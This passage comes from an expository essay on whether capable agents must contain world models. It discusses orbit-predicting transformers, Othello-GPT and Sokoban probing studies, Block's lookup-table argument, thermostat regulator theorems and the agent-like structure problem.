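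Even the random-walk network had a compression precision of only 0.50. The theorems about memory allow an agent to draw unnecessary distinctions, but here those distinctions involved errors, because a network that allows different continuations after two routes to the same situation must be wrong about what can follow at least one of them.

However, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a later analysis of this network's internal workings found a highly faithful map of Manhattan. A jumbled map drawn from a network's outputs is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks an accurate internal map.

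### Predicting orbits without forces

Newton's law of gravitation explains the orbits of planets, so we might expect a network that predicts orbits very well to contain it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

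The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. They reasoned that if it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should need only a few examples, but it predicted the forces poorly. When they searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they found a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

The selection argument fails here because predicting these orbits accurately did not require the force law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a fixed ellipse. Kepler described such ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network can do the same by fitting an ellipse to past positions and continuing it. The force on a planet also depends on the planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so positions alone give a network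 very little information about the size of the force. A simulation in which the planets disturbed one another's orbits would have been a better test.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network's design can determine whether it learns ellipses or forces. They first found a problem with how the original network received positions. Each coordinate was rounded into one of 7,000 bins, and the input didn't indicate which bins were neighbours. Each bin was 0.0143 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). One of the two time steps in the data was a week. In that time the Sun's pull bends the Earth's path by about 0.0145 units, so rounding could hide most of the effect.

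Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers exact coordinates and added noise during training to make them more stable. They then varied how many past positions the transformers could use, and scored how well a weighted sum of the transformers' internal activity matched physical quantities, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Past positions available | Match with forces | Match with the shape of the ellipse |
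|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks given more past positions also made better long-range predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Selection for accurate prediction would therefore keep the networks that fit ellipses and discard those that compute forces. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based networks would work in radically new situations, but they didn't test this.

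Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, dispute the original result on different grounds. They repeated the orbit experiment and argued that the extra training had damaged what the network already contained. When they left the network unchanged and fitted a weighted sum of its activity to the forces, the sum's estimates correlated at 0.91 with the true forces in unfamiliar solar systems. After the extra training, the network's own predictions correlated at only 0.05. The extra training examples all had a star of the same mass, and the network had lost much of its information about speed and distance.

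Extra training can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested a network that predicted a simulated supernova badly. A weighted sum of its activity hardly matched the explosion's energy, but after extra training, its predictions of the energy had a correlation of 0.71 with the true values. The method used by Vafa and colleagues therefore measures what a network learns easily from extra training, which may differ from what it had already learned.

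The correlation of 0.91 is also weaker evidence for Newton's law than it seems. For short time steps, a planet's next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × (time step)².

Anyone with an accurate forecast can rearrange this to get the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The calculation is a weighted sum of three positions, so it could recover the acceleration from any network that represents those positions well, including one that only fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues' ellipse-fitting networks contained a good deal of information about forces. Testing whether a network uses that information would require altering the information inside the network and seeing whether the predicted orbit changes.

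## Is the model inside the agent, or only readable from its behaviour?

A network that fits ellipses contains information about forces but may never use it. The theorems about goals similarly leave open whether an agent uses the information its policy contains. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it.

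In the example of the gate that opens 70% of the time, the agent might contain very little. A robot that bets on ten pushes needs eleven answers, one for each threshold from 0 to 10. The best answers are to sound the horn for thresholds 0 to 6 and flash the lamp for 7 to 10. The robot could just read these answers from a card. An observer who applies the recovery procedure would still get 0.65, as with any other perfect robot, although nothing in this one stores or calculates a probability.

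### Block's talking machine

Philosophers know this problem from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Block was arguing against the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. This view improves on the Turing test, in which a human judge has to tell a machine from a person, because human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program imitating a psychiatrist picked out words like "father" and returned stock questions about them, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

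Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and store them in a machine. At each turn, the machine finds a conversation that starts with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It always replies sensibly, but all it does is search a list. Block concluded that the only intelligence on display is the programmers'. But he thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because they processed information very differently from us.

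Hanoch Ben-Yami replied in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the lookup-table machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. Even if he is right about conversation, this doesn't help a selection argument. If a table succeeds at every task in the family, a theorem that assumes only success at those tasks can't rule it out.

### What the replies to the table establish

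The table still carries the information, which is all the recovery theorem establishes. The card's eleven answers are unlikely to be right by chance, since random answers would all be right only once in 2,048 tries on average. But trial and error could have corrected them one at a time, without a model at any stage.

Richens and colleagues add that a capable agent's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs, must encode a world model because the policy depends on them. But a researcher who records activations during a few tasks could miss information that the whole policy contains. A robot driving to the bakery with a printed list of turns reads only the entries for that trip, while an observer needs the entries for all 1,560 routes to draw the map. In a neural network, the weights (the fixed strengths of its connections) correspond to the printed list.

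Another reply is that the table would be impossibly large. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a goal can specify any set of the 100 state-action pairs, with any of three time limits. That makes about 4 × 10³⁰ goals with a single sub-goal, and sequences of sub-goals add more. The transition probabilities take only 1,900 numbers. The table's size doesn't refute Block's argument, which only requires the machine to be possible in principle, but it does rule out the table as an account of any agent that evolution or training could produce.

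But ruling out a complete table doesn't establish that the agent has a model. Suppose the robot has to bet on any number of pushes from 1 to 100. It could use:

- a table of all 5,150 answers;
- a list of 100 thresholds, one for each number of pushes, at which to change from the horn to the lamp; or
- the number 0.7 and a program that calculates the odds.

Alfred Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, points out that even the most efficiently encoded table keeps growing as entries are added. A storage limit will therefore eventually rule out storing the 5,150 answers. For a single gate, though, the 100 thresholds may take less storage than the program. With hundreds of gates, the program saves storage because they can all share it. What remains after the table is ruled out depends on how tight the limit is and how many tasks share the same facts.

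For a single task, a model may need no less storage than a table of the optimal policy. Harwood and colleagues calculate that an optimal policy for one task in the environment with 20 states and 5 actions conveys about 46 bits, which is also the size of a table of that policy. Because their prior makes every policy equally likely to be the optimal one, no encoding can be shorter on average. Real environments are more regular than this prior assumes, so some compression is usually possible, but a limit on storage still gives an agent with a single task little reason to have a model.

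### Brooks and the robots without models

Brooks, who called the world its own best model, had a different reason to doubt that agents need an internal model. He thought a machine can usually sense what it needs when it needs it. One of his laboratory's robots, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so the part that moved the arm only had to get a can between the fingers, without signalling the hand or recording where the can was.

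The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had described even simpler machines. In one, a light sensor on each side drives the wheel on the opposite side. If a lamp is to the left, the left sensor is more active, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle steers towards the lamp. Randall Beer later evolved simulated agents that caught falling circles and avoided falling diamonds. The agents told the shapes apart by moving from side to side beneath them, so this ability depended on the movement as well as on each agent's small neural network.

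These systems succeed because they can get the information they need from their surroundings in time. A robot that can push a gate, see whether it opens and try again doesn't need to know how often the gate opens. It needs that probability when it has to commit in advance, as in the bets or the choice between a bridge and a long detour. Looking at the gate shows whether it is open now, but not what would happen over the next ten pushes. Brooks's examples and the recovery theorem are therefore compatible. The dispute is about how much of intelligent behaviour requires committing in advance.

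### The beliefs of a thermostat

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile such simple agents with Conant and Ashby's claim that every good regulator is a model. They prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as evidence arrives. A belief here is a set of possibilities, without probabilities.

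Their theorem covers thermostats, which a commenter had raised as an objection to Harwood's earlier regulator theorem. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 21 degrees or above, turns it on at 19 or below, and otherwise leaves it alone. An observer decides that the goal is to stay between 19 and 21 degrees.

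1. The observer finds a set of situations that meet the goal and lead only to one another. Here they are on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.
2. The observer reads the beliefs from this set. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 19 or 20. When it is off, the belief is 20 or 21.
3. These beliefs update consistently. Someone who thinks the temperature is 19 or 20 and leaves the heater on should expect 20 or 21 a minute later. If the heater then switches off, the temperature must be 21, which fits the belief "20 or 21". If it stays on, the temperature must be 20, which fits "19 or 20".

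In step 3, the evidence would justify a more precise belief than the thermostat has. Virgo and colleagues allow this because an agent can forget. The general proof follows the same steps. The attributed belief is always true because the situations lead only to one another. Since all of these situations meet the goal, the belief always implies that the goal is met.

The beliefs depend on the observer's choices, so they can change while the thermostat stays the same. If the observer accepts any temperature from 18 to 22, the largest set of suitable situations gives "18 to 21" when the heater is on and "19 to 22" when it is off. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and treat the model as part of a stance an observer can take towards the system.

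This makes the conclusion too weak for a selection argument. The converse of the theorem also holds, so a regulator has beliefs of this kind exactly when it regulates successfully, and we learn nothing more about its mechanism by attributing them to it. The model needn't even describe the regulator's actual surroundings. If the same thermostat would work in a thousand differently built rooms, an observer can attribute a different model to it for each room.

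Virgo and colleagues call a doorstop's model trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. The simple agents of Braitenberg and Beer fall somewhere between the two. In the thermostat, the state of the heater narrows three possible temperatures to two. Such narrowing is a better reason to say that a system has a model than the mere possibility of interpreting it as having one, but Virgo and colleagues leave a general account of it for later work. Their theorem assumes that the agent and its environment are deterministic, and they say that extending it to chance events isn't straightforward.

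### The agent-like structure problem

A stronger theorem would constrain the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question now called the agent-like structure problem. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair (2024) proposes that this architecture has three parts: a world model that learns from observations, a planning module that uses the world model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that selects the preferred result.

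Altair imagines running every policy in a large class of environments and keeping those that perform well. The environments have to vary, because otherwise a simple trick can be enough. In mazes without loops, for example, a robot can always get out by keeping to the left wall. To exclude look-up tables, he limits the length of the policy's description. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, so with ten possible observations at each step it has 10²⁰ rows after 20 steps. He hopes for a formula that gives the least agent structure a policy could have, based on its length, running time and performance.

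Altair led a team of six people on this problem, but they ran out of time to find a theorem. He says there isn't even a conjecture yet, because nobody has defined the main terms. A theorem about mechanism would have to make at least these assumptions:

- **A definition of structure.** It has to distinguish two mechanisms that behave identically, and also say when two different-looking mechanisms both count as planners.
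- **A limit on storage.** If it is too tight, no successful policy fits. Altair sets it high enough for at least one true agent, which again requires a definition of an agent.
- **An allowance for computing time.** The robot with a street map has to search for a route, while the robot with a table finds its next turn in one step. Altair's outline has no limit on the time taken to choose. Adding one would favour tables and other stored answers.
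- **A search that finds short policies.** Evolution and training may stop at a longer one that works equally well.

Altair also suggests testing policies in new environments, where a finite table would run out of rows. *Behavior versus structure*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, says the reason to care about structure is that agent-like behaviour on some inputs needn't continue on others, while agent-like structure implies that it will. The claim about structure is too strong, since a robot that plans perfectly with a wrong map will still get lost.

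Altair would find a disproof equally exciting, but one would need more than a single odd mechanism. A comment on Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) points out that a counterexample might work only under very specific conditions, which would show that the problem's description left something out.

### Reading a board inside a network

No such theorem exists, but researchers can look inside particular networks. They can train a probe, a small program that reads some fact about the world from a network's activations. If the probe reads the fact correctly on new inputs, the activations contain that information. But a powerful probe can compute part of the answer itself. Richens and colleagues warn that the world model could be in the agent, in the probe or in the two together.

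An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. The researcher changes the activations so that the probe's reading changes, then checks whether the network behaves as if the world had changed in the same way.

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2022. They trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. A probe that used only weighted sums of the network's activations got about a fifth of the squares wrong, but a probe with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong. On an untrained network, the probe with the extra layer got about a quarter wrong, so it wasn't working out the board by itself. When the researchers edited the activations to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed, with few errors, to the moves that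 would be legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that can't occur in a real game.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that weighted sums were enough if the probe looked for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, which is what the network recorded, rather than whether it was black or white. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black to move is +1 and white to move is −1, then a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, which a weighted sum can't calculate. The robot that stored "exactly one is true" in a memory cell had the same problem. The first probe's failure therefore showed only that the researchers had guessed the wrong variables.

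Later work gave less support to the idea of a neat internal board. In 2024, a group including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager argued that the network works out the board with many separate rules about small patterns of squares. In 2025, Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained such a network a little further to output whole boards. Many of its boards were wrong but allowed the same next moves as the true ones. The original training had tested only legal moves, so this fits the rule that an agent can succeed without drawing distinctions its tasks never test.

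Othello-GPT is also weak evidence for the kind of model in the recovery theorem. Richens and colleagues distinguish a representation of the world's present state from a model that predicts the effects of actions, and the probes found a representation of the present state. The network also doesn't choose moves in order to win.

A compact internal state may describe only how an environment behaves under one controller, rather than the whole environment. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a hidden switch. One action resets the switch at random, another leaves it alone, and the agent gets an unreliable reading after each. An agent could leave the switch alone indefinitely and keep collecting evidence, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But if a controller always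 resets the switch after leaving it alone at most twice, its interaction with the switch can be modelled with only five states. A researcher who found those five states inside a network might report a world model, when the network had captured only what happens under that controller.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

A 2025 study by Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The agent's designers had trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a model or a planning procedure. The recovery theorem doesn't cover Sokoban, because the theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other, and a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

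Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes could read these moves from the agent's activations before the agent made them. The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent replaced parts that wouldn't work. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different route, the agent usually took that route. Extra time before its first move also improved its plans.

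This is much better evidence of planning than success at the puzzles would be, but it doesn't explain how the agent knows what a push will do. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues studied a similar Sokoban network later in 2025 and found part of the answer in its weights. Certain groups of weights extend a planned path from one square to the next, which amounts to a small transition model. The strength of the activity along a path acts like an estimate of the path's value and determines which of two competing paths the network keeps.

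The network therefore has rough counterparts of all three parts in Altair's definition, but they aren't separate modules. The same activations carry both the plan and its value, each layer has its own version of both, and the network plans for each box separately. A theorem that required a separate world model, planner and set of values would wrongly exclude it.

Researchers have also found signs of looking ahead in a chess network and a language model. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues reported that the chess network Leela represents its own best move two turns ahead in some positions, and that interfering with this representation worsens its choice of current move. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that one of the company's language models represented candidate rhymes before writing the second line of a couplet. When they suppressed one of these rhymes, the model ended the line with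 a different word. Because these are individual cases in which researchers were looking for planning, they show that training can produce it, but not how often it does.

### Are intervention tests circular?

Richens and colleagues object to using interventions to establish that an agent has a world model. The test requires the agent to adapt its behaviour correctly after each intervention, but according to Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that adapts well enough must already have a causal model. They argue that relying on such adaptation therefore risks assuming that the agent has a world model in order to prove it.

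The objection applies to an argument that assumes the consistency, but an experimenter measures it, and the agent can fail the test. If the Sokoban agent had ignored the edited plan, Bush and colleagues would have had evidence against their interpretation. It isn't circular to find that an agent meets a theorem's condition and then draw the theorem's conclusion. The reasoning can become circular if researchers try many layers and strengths of intervention, keep the one that works, and then cite its success as independent evidence. Testing the chosen intervention on new cases reduces that risk.

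A bigger problem is that the usual interventions can't rule out a look-up table. Suppose the robot with the printed list keeps a record of its current junction. If someone changes that record from the depot to the market, the robot will make the turns that are right for the market. It passes the test because the record guides its behaviour, but it has no map. The edits to Othello-GPT's board likewise change only a record of the present state.

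To tell this robot from the one with a stored map, the experimenter has to change a fact about how the world works, such as a street, rather than the record of the robot's location. The weights that extend paths in the Sokoban network would be a good place for such a test, because the network applies the same weights to every square of every puzzle.
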